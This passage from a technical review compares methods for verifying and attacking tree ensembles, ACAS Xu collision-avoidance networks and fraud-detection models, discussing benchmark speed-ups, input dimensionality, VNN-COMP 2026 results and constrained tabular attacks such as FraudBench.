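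Devos and colleagues also repeated seven of the earlier comparisons with a newer solver. They kept the number and depth of the trees but retuned the learning rate, so the models were similar but not identical. Both speed-ups from 2021 are relative to the exact method.

| Dataset | Exact time, 2019 | Exact time, 2021 | Merging speed-up, 2019 | Merging speed-up, 2021 | Veritas speed-up, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
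| ijcnn1 | 4.64 s | 9.31 s | 46 | 3 | 28 |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 44 min | 3,163 | 922 | 1,828 |
| Covtype | 355 s | 37.3 s | 105 | 13 | 74 |
| Webspam | 47.2 s | 36.2 s | 117 | 31 | 27 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 23.0 s | 0.66 s | 39 | 9 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 367 s | 30.2 s | 71 | 7 | 14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,150 s | 85.2 s | 97 | 337 | 13 |

HIGGS still has the largest speed-up, but the speed-ups on the other datasets vary too much between studies to be treated as fixed properties of the data. On ijcnn1, merging was 46 times as fast as the exact method in one study and three times as fast in the other. Merging times also varied widely within the 2021 study, averaging 2.8 seconds per ijcnn1 record with a standard deviation of 26 seconds. Veritas had steadier times and always had the better average bound, between 86% and 99.5% of the exact value.

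The model for telling 2s from 6s had the most trees and tied for the most features, yet the exact method took only 0.66 seconds per digit and beat Veritas. Devos and colleagues could not explain this. The trees are only four levels deep, which may be part of the reason, but the exact method was much slower at the same depth in 2019.

A 2020 version of the Veritas paper controlled the difficulty more directly. Devos and colleagues placed random limits on the features of four datasets, so that between 10% and nearly all of the leaves remained reachable, and searched for the ensemble's highest possible output. They treated the problems with few reachable leaves as the easiest, because fewer combinations of leaves remain. A small perturbation ball also reduces the number of reachable leaves, so verifying a single record can be fast even when answering the same question for the whole input space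 is infeasible.

Two studies from 2026 address that larger question by examining sensitivity, which is whether any two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as age or sex, can receive different predictions. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, prove that deciding this is NP-hard even if every tree makes only one test. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up exactly to a target. Each number becomes a 0/1 feature, and a tree adds that number to the score if the feature is 1. One further feature shifts the score by just enough to change the prediction if the selected numbers add up to the target. A longer list therefore needs more features. Varshney and colleagues also show that the problem for such trees takes only polynomial time if the number of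 features outside the chosen set is bounded.

Ordinary robustness is much easier to verify when each tree has only one test. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can then choose the best value of each feature separately, because no tree combines two features and changing one feature does not use up the budget for another. Running time can therefore grow exponentially with the number of movable features only when trees combine features.

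Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count how many regions of the input space are sensitive, which is harder than finding one example. They recommend measuring a model by its number of distinct thresholds, since this reflects both the number of trees and their depth. Their tool, XCount, solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, and fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

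They trained models with 10 to 100 trees and depths of 3 to 6 on each of ten datasets. The largest number of thresholds was 1,176 for diabetes and 1,301 for covtype. Diabetes has only eight columns and covtype has 54, but 44 of covtype's are 0/1 columns, which normally contribute only one distinct threshold each, so nearly all of its thresholds must lie in its ten measurements. Diabetes can be a demanding test for a verifier if the ensemble is large enough, but it was an easy one in the 2019 comparison because the ensemble had only 20 shallow trees.

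## Faster repeated attacks on trees: a speed test limited to datasets with many features

To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator attacks the same model thousands of times, once for each test record. Most attack programs start from scratch on every record. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues exploit the fact that successful attacks on one tree ensemble keep changing the same few features. When they generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

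Their method finds those features, holds the others fixed and searches the smaller remaining problem. They tested it only on datasets with many features, and gave two reasons for excluding the rest, one about speed and one about the meaning of the budget.

### Pruning the trees

Once a feature is fixed, a tree no longer needs to test it. The method deletes every node that tests a fixed feature and keeps only the branch that the record takes there. The lender's three trees, which approve any total of zero or more, show what this does for the refused applicant (income 0.42, debt 0.30). At ε = 0.2, the results are:

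| Features the attacker may change | Leaves left | Highest possible total | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 8 | +4 | Attack found |
| Debt only | 5 | +3 | Attack found |
| Income only | 5 | −2 | No attack found |

With income fixed, trees A and B shrink to one leaf each, and the search only has to try the three leaves of tree C. It finds that lowering debt to 0.15 gets the applicant approved. This attack also works on the original model, because the applicant's income is still 0.42 and the perturbed record could never have entered the deleted branches.

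With debt fixed instead, the search fails, although the applicant is not robust. The failure shows only that no attack works through income alone.

Cascioli and colleagues therefore offer two versions. The pruned search stops after a failure. The mixed search attacks the full ensemble after a failure or a timeout. It finds an attack whenever the full search would, so it leaves measured robust accuracy unchanged.

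The mixed search can miss the minimal adversarial perturbation because it accepts the first attack it finds on the pruned trees, and a closer attack may change a feature that the search held fixed. With an exact attack on boosted trees, the mixed search raised the average distance from 0.018 to 0.038 on covtype and from 0.006 to 0.020 on MNIST. An evaluator who reports average distances should use the full search.

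### Choosing how many features to keep

The program first attacks 100 records with the full search and ranks the features by how often the attacks changed them. It then keeps the top 5% and attacks another 100 records with the mixed search to count the attacks that the pruned search misses. If the pruned search misses too many, the program tries 10%, then 20%, then 30%, with 100 new records each time. If 30% also fails, it uses 40% without testing it, since a larger subset would save too little time.

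A subset passes if it misses no more than about 16 attacks in 100. The researchers set this limit using a statistical test, to be 90% confident that the true miss rate was below 25% after allowing for up to four tests.

A stricter or looser target can slow the mixed search. On miniboone, a physics dataset, the mixed search was 6.3 times as fast as the full search with a target of 25%. With a target of 5%, the program kept more features, and the mixed search was 3.7 times as fast. With a target of 50%, the program kept so few features that it often had to run the full search as well, and the mixed search was only 1.9 times as fast at the usual confidence level.

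### The speed gains

The experiments covered ten datasets with 33 to 784 features. Each dataset had two classes or was converted to two. For each dataset, the researchers trained boosted trees, a random forest and a GROOT forest, which is a random forest trained to resist attacks. They attacked 10,000 test records per model with the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues and with Veritas, the faster search by Devos and colleagues.

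The pruned search was 1.4 to 36.2 times as fast as the full search, with an average of 9. The mixed search was 1.1 to 20.5 times as fast, with an average of 4. A few very large speedups raise these averages. Across the 60 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the median speedup was 5.7 times for the pruned search and just under 3 times for the mixed search.

On average, the program kept 17% of the features. It missed 7.5% of the attacks on average and 17.1% at most, not counting searches that ran out of time. With those searches included, the pruned search found 90% of the available attacks on average, but only 67% in its worst case, a random forest for the vehicle dataset.

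Some of the speedup comes from stopping the pruned search sooner. The full search had up to a minute per record, while the pruned search had one second with the exact method and 0.1 seconds with Veritas. When Cascioli and colleagues varied the time limit for Veritas on the same Fashion-MNIST data and forest, the pruned search was 7.9 times as fast as the full search with a limit of 0.001 seconds, but only 1.1 times as fast with a limit of one second.

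The mixed search gains less because it repeats its failures. If the pruned search is s times as fast as the full one and a share p of the records need both, then

mixed speed-up = 1 / (1/s + p)

provided that the repeated searches take an average amount of time. They often take longer. For the roadsafety forest under Veritas, s was 33.5 and p was 11.6%, which gives a speed-up of 6.9, but the actual figure was 3.1. The records that needed a second search made up about an eighth of the total and took over a quarter of the original running time.

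The formula also implies a limit on the speedup that doesn't depend on the number of features. The pruned search cannot succeed on a robust record, so p is at least the share of robust records. That share was usually tiny in these experiments because the budgets were large enough to allow an attack on almost every record. For covtype's boosted trees, only about 0.4% of the records had no attack within the budget. Gerlach and colleagues, by contrast, chose budgets at which about 90% of the correctly classified records remained robust. At such a budget, the mixed search could be only about 1.1 times as fast as the full search, even with thousands of features, unless the robust records were unusually quick to check.

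### Why small datasets were left out

Cascioli and colleagues write that the method makes sense "only when the dataset has a large number of dimensions". In an appendix, they report no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, or on fully categorical ones, "where the l∞ norm loses meaning". They give no timings for either group.

The subset sizes show why a narrow table leaves little room for improvement:

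| Features in the dataset | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (diabetes) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 (breast-cancer) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 33 (roadsafety) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 39 | 78 | 157 | 235 | 314 |

For diabetes, the first two subset sizes are both less than one feature. If the program rounds up, it tests the single most frequently changed feature twice, then two features, then three. The largest subset holds at most four. A model that relies on glucose, weight and age together might well have attacks that need a combination of features outside that subset, and each time the subset search misses an attack, the mixed search has to return to the full ensemble.

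A dataset can also have too few records. Choosing a subset takes between 200 and 500 attacks, but the diabetes test set in Chen and colleagues' experiments had only 154 records, so the program would run out before it finished checking its first subset. There would also be little time to save, since the exact method attacks all 154 in less than ten seconds. On the forest for the prostate dataset, by contrast, the exact method had attacked only about a third of the 10,000 records when it reached the six-hour limit.

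These are good reasons to expect no benefit on the diabetes dataset, but only some of them concern the number of columns. An eight-column table with a million records would have enough data, and a very large ensemble would make the full search slow, although the subsets would still be coarse. The experiments do not include such a case, but they do vary model size on MNIST, where the full search slowed much more than the pruned search as trees were added or made deeper.

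### Feature count and speed gain

Above the cutoff of 25 features, the speedup does not consistently rise or fall with the number of features. This table compares Veritas on random forests with the exact attack on boosted trees.

| Dataset | Features | Full search, Veritas on forests | Pruned speed-up, Veritas on forests | Pruned speed-up, exact attack on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadsafety | 33 | 40.6 min | 33.5 | 3.0 |
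| HIGGS | 33 | 41.8 min | 21.4 | 4.1 |
| Sensorless | 48 | 4.1 min | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Miniboone | 51 | 12.9 min | 11.8 | 9.0 or 10.9 |
| Covtype | 54 | 45 s | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Vehicle | 101 | 42.8 min | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Prostate | 103 | 23.7 min | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| Webspam | 254 | 12.9 min | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 6.6 min | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| MNIST | 784 | 3.3 min | 3.2 | 6.9 |

(The paper gives two figures for miniboone. It also lists 33 features for HIGGS, compared with 28 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.)

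With Veritas on forests, the gains are largest on the two datasets with the fewest features and smallest on the two with the most. The rank correlation between feature count and gain is −0.79 in this setting, but +0.49 with the exact attack on boosted trees. Ten datasets are too few to establish either trend, and because the correlation changes sign with the attack and the model, feature count is not a sound basis for predicting the gain on a new dataset.

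The speedup also differed between the two image datasets, which have the same number of features. When Veritas attacked GROOT forests with the same number of trees and maximum depth, the pruned search was 36.2 times as fast as the full search on Fashion-MNIST and 1.7 times as fast on MNIST.

The full search time predicts the speed-up better for the forests under Veritas, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This is partly because the speed-up is defined as the full search time divided by the pruned search time. The correlation still makes practical sense, because pruning can save little time on a search that already finishes quickly. The individual speed-ups are also uncertain. The full search on roadsafety averaged 40.6 minutes over five versions of the forest, with a standard deviation of 14.7 minutes. If the full search were one standard deviation faster or slower, the speed-up would be about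 22 or 46 instead of 33.5.

### Coded categories in the remaining datasets

The cutoff removes narrow tables and fully categorical ones, but a wide table with many coded categories can stay in, as Covtype does. The version used in the experiments has the same columns as the original in the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The budgets were 0.1 for boosted trees, 0.3 for random forests and 0.4 for GROOT forests, all too small to move a value in a wilderness or soil column across a threshold at 0.5.

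Only the ten measurements among covtype's 54 columns were movable. The program usually kept three columns, so it was choosing three out of ten rather than three out of 54. An evaluator could have fixed the other 44 without missing any attacks. Even so, pruning made the exact attack on the random forest 11 times as fast. Some of that gain may come from removing tests on the 0/1 columns, which the exact method otherwise includes in its program. Covtype is therefore a valid dataset for timing attacks, but it doesn't show that the method works when an attacker can change 54 features.

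Roadsafety, the dataset with the largest gain for Veritas on forests, raises more doubts about what the perturbations mean. OpenML's *road-safety* (2023) contains British police records of road accidents in which someone was injured. The task is to predict the driver's sex from the other 32 columns. At least 11 of these are categories stored as numbers, such as vehicle type, manoeuvre and police force. One column contains codes for 324 local authorities. If those codes were consecutive, the forest's budget of 0.12 would let an attacker move an accident up to 38 authorities along the list in either direction.

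The table also gives each location twice, as longitude and latitude and as national grid coordinates. An l-infinity attacker can move the longitude east and the grid reference west, so that the two no longer describe the same place. A speed-up of 33.5 times on such attacks saves computation, but many of the altered records may not correspond to any accident the police could have recorded.

### Reporting the excluded datasets

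Cascioli and colleagues state the limit on small datasets, which many evaluators would omit. Timings for two or three of these datasets would make the statement more useful. For example, a practitioner should avoid the method on the diabetes dataset if it takes twice as long as the full search, but could use it without harm if it takes the same time. The evaluator can leave these timings out of the average speed-up as long as they are reported beside it.

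Reporting the average number of movable features per record would also help. An evaluator could first fix the features that cannot move, time the search, and then measure how much more time the learned subset saves. This would separate the speedup achieved without missing attacks from the speedup that risks missing some. The share of records with no attack belongs in the same table, because it limits the mixed search.

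Gerlach and colleagues handled a similar case by keeping the small datasets, including Wine, which has 178 records and 13 features. They conclude that searching for a budget with smaller forests would mainly help on datasets that are hard to verify, since the ordinary search takes little computation on the others. On Wine, an ordinary random forest had an accuracy of 97% and a robust accuracy of 86% at a budget of 0.05, and a robustly trained forest raised robust accuracy to 88%.

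Wine would fall below the cutoff of 25 features, but the loss of 11 percentage points under attack is as real as it would be on a dataset with more features. The same applies to a hospital's diabetes model with eight inputs. A faster attack would save its evaluators only a few seconds, which is a good reason to leave the dataset out of a speed comparison. The model's robustness still matters, because a small error in a blood test could change a patient's diagnosis.

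## Aircraft collision avoidance: a useful benchmark with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has only five inputs, fewer than the number of columns in the diabetes table, yet researchers have used the networks to test neural network verifiers since 2017. These networks are the strongest case against excluding data only because it is low-dimensional.

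The inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 5 × 9 = 45 networks applies. The previous advice is a category, like soil type or occupation, but it selects a network rather than being an input, so no perturbation can produce a value halfway between "weak left" and "strong right".

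Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) between its inputs and the scores. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its own inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

### Properties in feet and radians

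*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten properties for these networks. Most of them set a separate interval for each of some or all of the inputs and specify which advice the network must or must not give. Property 5 requires the network to advise "strong right" throughout a region where the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The full ranges in this table are the limits of property 7, which covers encounters at every angle.

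| Input | Interval in property 5 | Full range | Share of full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 250 to 400 feet | 0 to 60,760 feet | 0.25% |
| Angle to the intruder | 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11° to 23° to the left) | −π to π | 3.2% |
| Intruder's relative heading | −3.1416 to −3.1366 radians | −π to π | 0.08% |
| Own speed | 100 to 400 feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | 27% |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 400 feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | 33% |

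No uniform budget can describe this region. Suppose an evaluator scales every input to run from 0 to 1 and centers a perturbation ball on the region. The ball needs a budget of 0.17 to cover all the intruder speeds, but that budget also lets the distance change by about 10,000 feet and the angle by 60° in either direction. The ball then includes intruders almost two miles away and intruders on the right, for which a strong right turn may well be the wrong advice. To stay inside the region, the ball can have a budget of at most 0.0004, which lets the speeds change by less than half a foot per second.

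Separate intervals also remove the need to assume that the true label stays the same across the ball, because the property specifies the correct advice for the whole region. They can handle circular angles, which caused problems in covtype. Property 6, for example, covers distant intruders that are not ahead of the aircraft, with angles from 0.7 to π or from −π to −0.7. These two ranges meet directly behind the aircraft.

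A failure is easier to judge when the property has a plain meaning. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Property 8 also failed on the one network it covers. The counterexample confirmed a real discrepancy with the lookup table, which had already appeared in simulations and was to be fixed by retraining.

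### A uniform budget on the same networks

Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks with an ordinary l-infinity budget, at five arbitrary input points.

| Budget | Points proved robust | Time for point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 5 of 5 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 3 of 5 | 22 minutes |
| 0.075 | 3 of 5 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1 | 3 of 5 | 4 hours |

These results are harder to interpret than the properties, because Katz and colleagues do not state the budget's unit. In the original units, a budget of 0.1 is about an inch of distance but nearly 6° of angle. If each input is scaled to a range of width 1, the same budget is a nautical mile of distance, 36° in each angle and over 100 feet per second in each speed. Moving an intruder a nautical mile closer and 36° further round creates a different encounter, so the advice should be allowed to change. Katz and colleagues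 expect that acceptable budgets will differ between points and will have to be set individually.

The times show that a problem with only five inputs can still be hard. Point 5 has the same network and inputs in every row, but proving it robust took over 2,000 times as long at the largest budget as at the smallest. Checking property 6 took 50 hours, and the check of property 7 timed out.

### Cutting the input box in half

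Reluplex, the verifier in these experiments, works on the network's ReLU units, each of which is either active and outputs its input, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function that standard methods can check. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to. It proved property 3 for 42 networks with 52,080 splits in total.

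With five inputs, a verifier can divide the input box instead. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduces ReluVal, a verifier that calculates a range for the network's output from the ranges of its inputs. If the output range satisfies the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise, ReluVal checks a few sample points for a violation, then cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

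Their small example has two inputs, a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires an output of at most 20.

The first unit ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so the simplest calculation gives an output between 0 and 22. That range is too loose to prove the property, because an output of 22 would require the distance to be 6 in one unit and 4 in the other at the same time. Splitting the angle's range at 3 gives output ranges of 2 to 16 and 6 to 20, which prove the property. Splitting the distance's range at 5 instead would still leave a maximum of 21.

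ReluVal therefore cuts the input whose interval has the largest effect on the output. It estimates this effect by multiplying the interval's width by the steepest possible slope. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 for the angle and 2 × 1 = 2 for the distance, so ReluVal cuts the angle. Choosing inputs this way reduced running time by up to 96% compared with cutting them in a fixed order.

ReluVal also carries formulas through the network where it can. In the example, the output simplifies to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so no cut is needed. In a real network, ReluVal can't carry an exact formula through a unit whose sum might be positive or negative. Cutting helps here as well, because smaller boxes leave fewer such units.

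### Why the method needs few inputs

Halving every one of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes, and k rounds of halving produce

number of boxes = 2^(d × k)

| Inputs | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 784 | about 10²³⁶ | about 10⁴⁷² | about 10⁷⁰⁸ |

A computer can check 32,768 small boxes, and can do so in parallel because the boxes are independent. It could not finish a single round for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

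ReluVal does not have to complete a round, since it cuts one input at a time and stops wherever a proof succeeds. This helps only if a single cut makes a noticeable difference. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d inputs that all matter equally. Halving one input's interval narrows the output range by 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on an MNIST network. It proved 956 of 1,000 images robust at a budget of 1 (presumably one grey level out of 255) and 721 at a budget of 2. At larger budgets, the share fell quickly and more searches ran out of time.

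Splitting on internal units suits such a network better. The number of possible splits depends on how many units have an uncertain state within the ball, regardless of the number of input pixels, and each split removes one source of non-linearity completely. A split may also determine the state of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, Reluplex could work out the state of all the rest. Modern tools may use both methods. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on the inputs of small networks and the internal units of large ones.

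On the ACAS Xu networks, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. Across the 15 properties they checked, the speedup ranged from none on property 2 to 24,580 times on a property they had added. For property 5, the time fell from 6.4 hours to under four minutes. The total time for all 15 fell by a factor of only about 8.5, because ReluVal needed 33 hours for property 2 alone. This total counts Reluplex's unfinished runs up to the point where they stopped. Some of the gain comes from using several processor cores in parallel, which is difficult with Reluplex.

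The comparison also showed that, for two networks, rounding errors had led Reluplex to report violations of property 2 that did not exist.

### ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs verifiers on common benchmarks every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the latest report, still lists ACAS Xu in the main track, which consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include. ACAS Xu has 186 instances, each pairing a property with a network. Four properties are checked on all 45 networks, and six are checked on one network each. The time limit is 116 seconds per instance.

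Three of the 13 tools solved all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a verifier written with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Six others solved more than 95%. Vibecheck and PyRAT each took less than six seconds on each of the first 55 instances. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network on property 1 and ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. Some of this improvement is due to hardware, since the leading tools now use graphics processors.

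A tool earns the same points for any correct answer within the time limit, so the three tools that solved all of ACAS Xu tie. This makes the benchmark saturated in practice for ranking the best verifiers, although the organisers do not call it saturated. They give every benchmark in the track the same weight and set no minimum number of inputs.

SuperSimple, one of the entrants, is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then tries to bound the output without splitting anything. Its developer suggests a more formal test, in which a benchmark is largely solved if SuperSimple handles almost every instance. The table gives the share of instances solved in several benchmarks; a dash means the report lists no result for SuperSimple.

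| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% | – |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a controller) | 6 | 100% | 100% | 10% | – |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 80% | 79% | 59.5% | 16.5% |
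| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

By this test, MalBeWare is largely solved despite its 4,000 inputs, while ACAS Xu is not, because a tool that cannot split fails to solve half of its instances. As with tree ensembles, the number of inputs is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks also have five inputs, but they have up to 68 million parameters, and even the best tools left one of the 21 instances unsolved.

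ACAS Xu also remains useful for catching mistakes in verifiers. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The tool ACT solved 95.7% of the instances, but three penalties cut its score to 71.5 out of 100. Agate received 46 penalties, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. For a new verifier, 186 instances on which three leading tools agree are a good check of correctness, even if the running times are little help in judging which leading tool is faster.

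Researchers can make the benchmark harder without adding inputs. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units in an uncertain state. The networks used to build its 2026 benchmark include ACAS Xu and image classifiers, and PyRAT solved 78% of the instances. The competition's secondary track also has a new set of 50 problems, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", in a format that can express properties involving several networks. On these problems, α,β-CROWN solved 100%, PyRAT 80%, Vibecheck 76% and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, 64%.

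## Fraud and credit data: the same budget under three testing rules

The collision-avoidance networks came with separate limits for distance, angle and speed. Fraud detectors seldom have such limits, although their columns differ just as much. Most attacks were designed for images. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which introduces a reinforcement-learning attack on card-fraud detectors, reports that only a handful of researchers have studied attacks on such systems. An evaluator who borrows an image attack must decide what to do with the impossible payments and loans it produces. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much that decision matters, keeping the model, records and budget the same and changing only the testing rule.

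### Four datasets and one budget

| Dataset | Records | Columns after encoding | Fraud or default | What a valid record must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 188 | 20% | The monthly payment follows from the amount, interest rate and term; open accounts do not exceed total accounts; the loan has one term |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 537 | 3.5% | Each payment has one product code and one card type; amounts and counts are not negative |
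| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 75 | 0.6% | Each payment has one state, purchase category and gender; amounts and locations are in range |
| Anonymised card payments | 284,807 | 30 | 0.17% | No rules |

Zeng and colleagues use a tenth of each dataset, standardise the numerical columns and one-hot encode the categories. Their budget of 0.1 therefore allows each numerical value to change by up to 0.1 standard deviations and each one-hot value by up to 0.1.

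Their main attack on neural networks is CAPGD, which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, designed for tables. It takes ten steps in directions that increase the model's error, and halves the step size when progress stalls. FraudBench runs it under three rules, the last of which has two versions:

- Unconstrained: the attack may produce any record within the budget.
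- Filtering: the attack runs as before, and the evaluator then discards every invalid record.
- Repair: after each step, the program clips the record to the budget and then corrects certain columns to make them valid.
- Repair with a mask: the program also freezes the columns that a real attacker could not change, such as entries from a credit bureau.

A feasible success is a record that changes the model's prediction and satisfies all the validity rules. These are the average numbers over three runs for a neural network without any defence:

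| Dataset | Filtering | Repair | Repair with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

### Why almost nothing survives the filter

On the Lending Club data, a formula connects four columns. If L is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the term in months, then

monthly payment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

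A 36-month loan of $10,000 at 12% a year has a monthly payment of $332. With the standard deviations given earlier for Lending Club, the budget lets an attacker raise the amount by $836 and the interest rate by 0.45 percentage points. With both increases, the payment must be $362. An unconstrained attack moves the payment in whichever direction most increases the model's error, so it would match $362 only by chance. The repair rule overwrites the payment with $362, and the attack continues from a valid loan.

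One-hot columns cause the same problem on the other two datasets. The attack usually makes small changes to several columns in a block, which leaves a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the share of unconstrained records that were valid was zero to three decimal places. We therefore learn little about the model from a count of zero after filtering, because an attack that ignores the rules would produce invalid records against almost any model.

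The yield also depends on the attack. On Lending Club, 0.1% of the records from CAPGD were valid, compared with 39% from Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that increase the error. (Some of the 39% may be records that Square Attack left unchanged.)

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, had already found this pattern on Lending Club data, using Euclidean distance. An ordinary gradient attack changed the prediction for 22% of the loans but never produced a valid record. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record near each example the attack had produced, but none of the records it found still fooled the model. A search with validity as one of its objectives from the start succeeded on 97%.

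Repairing during the attack works better because each new step can take the previous repair into account. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues tested the attack without the repair after each step on five kinds of neural network. This weakened the attack on Lending Club, where the networks' accuracy under attack rose by 4 to 24 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed on three other datasets, presumably because their rules are mostly inequalities, which allow a range of values, while Lending Club's payment formula allows only one.

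However, repair can push a record outside the budget. In the example, it raised the payment by $30, but if payments had a standard deviation of $250, the budget would allow only $25. The 2024 attack checks the final distance and rejects records that have moved too far, while FraudBench's published procedure checks only the prediction and the validity rules. Some of FraudBench's feasible successes on Lending Club may therefore lie slightly outside the perturbation ball. They would be no less realistic, since a larger loan automatically means a larger payment.

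### Precision-recall scores

Because fraud is rare, a model can be highly accurate by calling every payment legitimate. Zeng and colleagues therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged records that are frauds or defaults, and recall is the share of all frauds or defaults that the model flags. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data.

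| Dataset | Random ranking | No attack | Unconstrained | Filtering | Repair | Repair with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

The Lending Club score is the same under three of the rules because it cannot fall any further. When 20% of loans default, even a ranking that puts every default below every repaid loan scores about 0.11. The attack succeeded completely under all three, and only the counts show whether the loans were valid.

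The filtered scores are almost identical to the scores without an attack, including on IEEE-CIS, where no attacked record passed the filter. The program presumably restores the original record whenever it rejects an attacked one. If so, a high filtered score means that the filter caught the invalid records, and Zeng and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness. The score would fairly estimate security only if the attacker knew nothing about the validity rules and never learned from a rejected payment.

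### Why a mask raises one count and lowers another

A mask limits the attacker, so it seems odd that it produced 761 more feasible successes on Lending Club. The total number of changed predictions, valid or not, explains this. Dividing the feasible successes by their share of all successes gives approximately:

| Dataset | Rule | Changed predictions | Share feasible | Feasible successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
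| Lending Club | Repair | 2,829 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club | Repair with a mask | 2,832 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repair | 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repair with a mask | 4 | 100% | 4.3 |

On Lending Club, the mask left the number of changed predictions almost exactly the same and made all of them valid. The repair step there corrects only the monthly payment, so without a mask the attack can still break other rules, for instance by raising the number of open accounts above the total number of accounts. Both numbers come from the borrower's credit file, so the mask presumably prevents this by freezing them. The borrower can still change the loan amount and other self-reported fields, and those were enough to fool the model.

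On IEEE-CIS, too, every attack that succeeded under the mask was valid, but the mask prevented nearly all the attacks that had succeeded without it. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the columns the model relies on, many of which are internal to the payment system and can't be changed by a fraudster. The precision-recall score supports their explanation. Under attack, it rose from 0.079 without the mask to 0.412 with it, close to the 0.433 without an attack.

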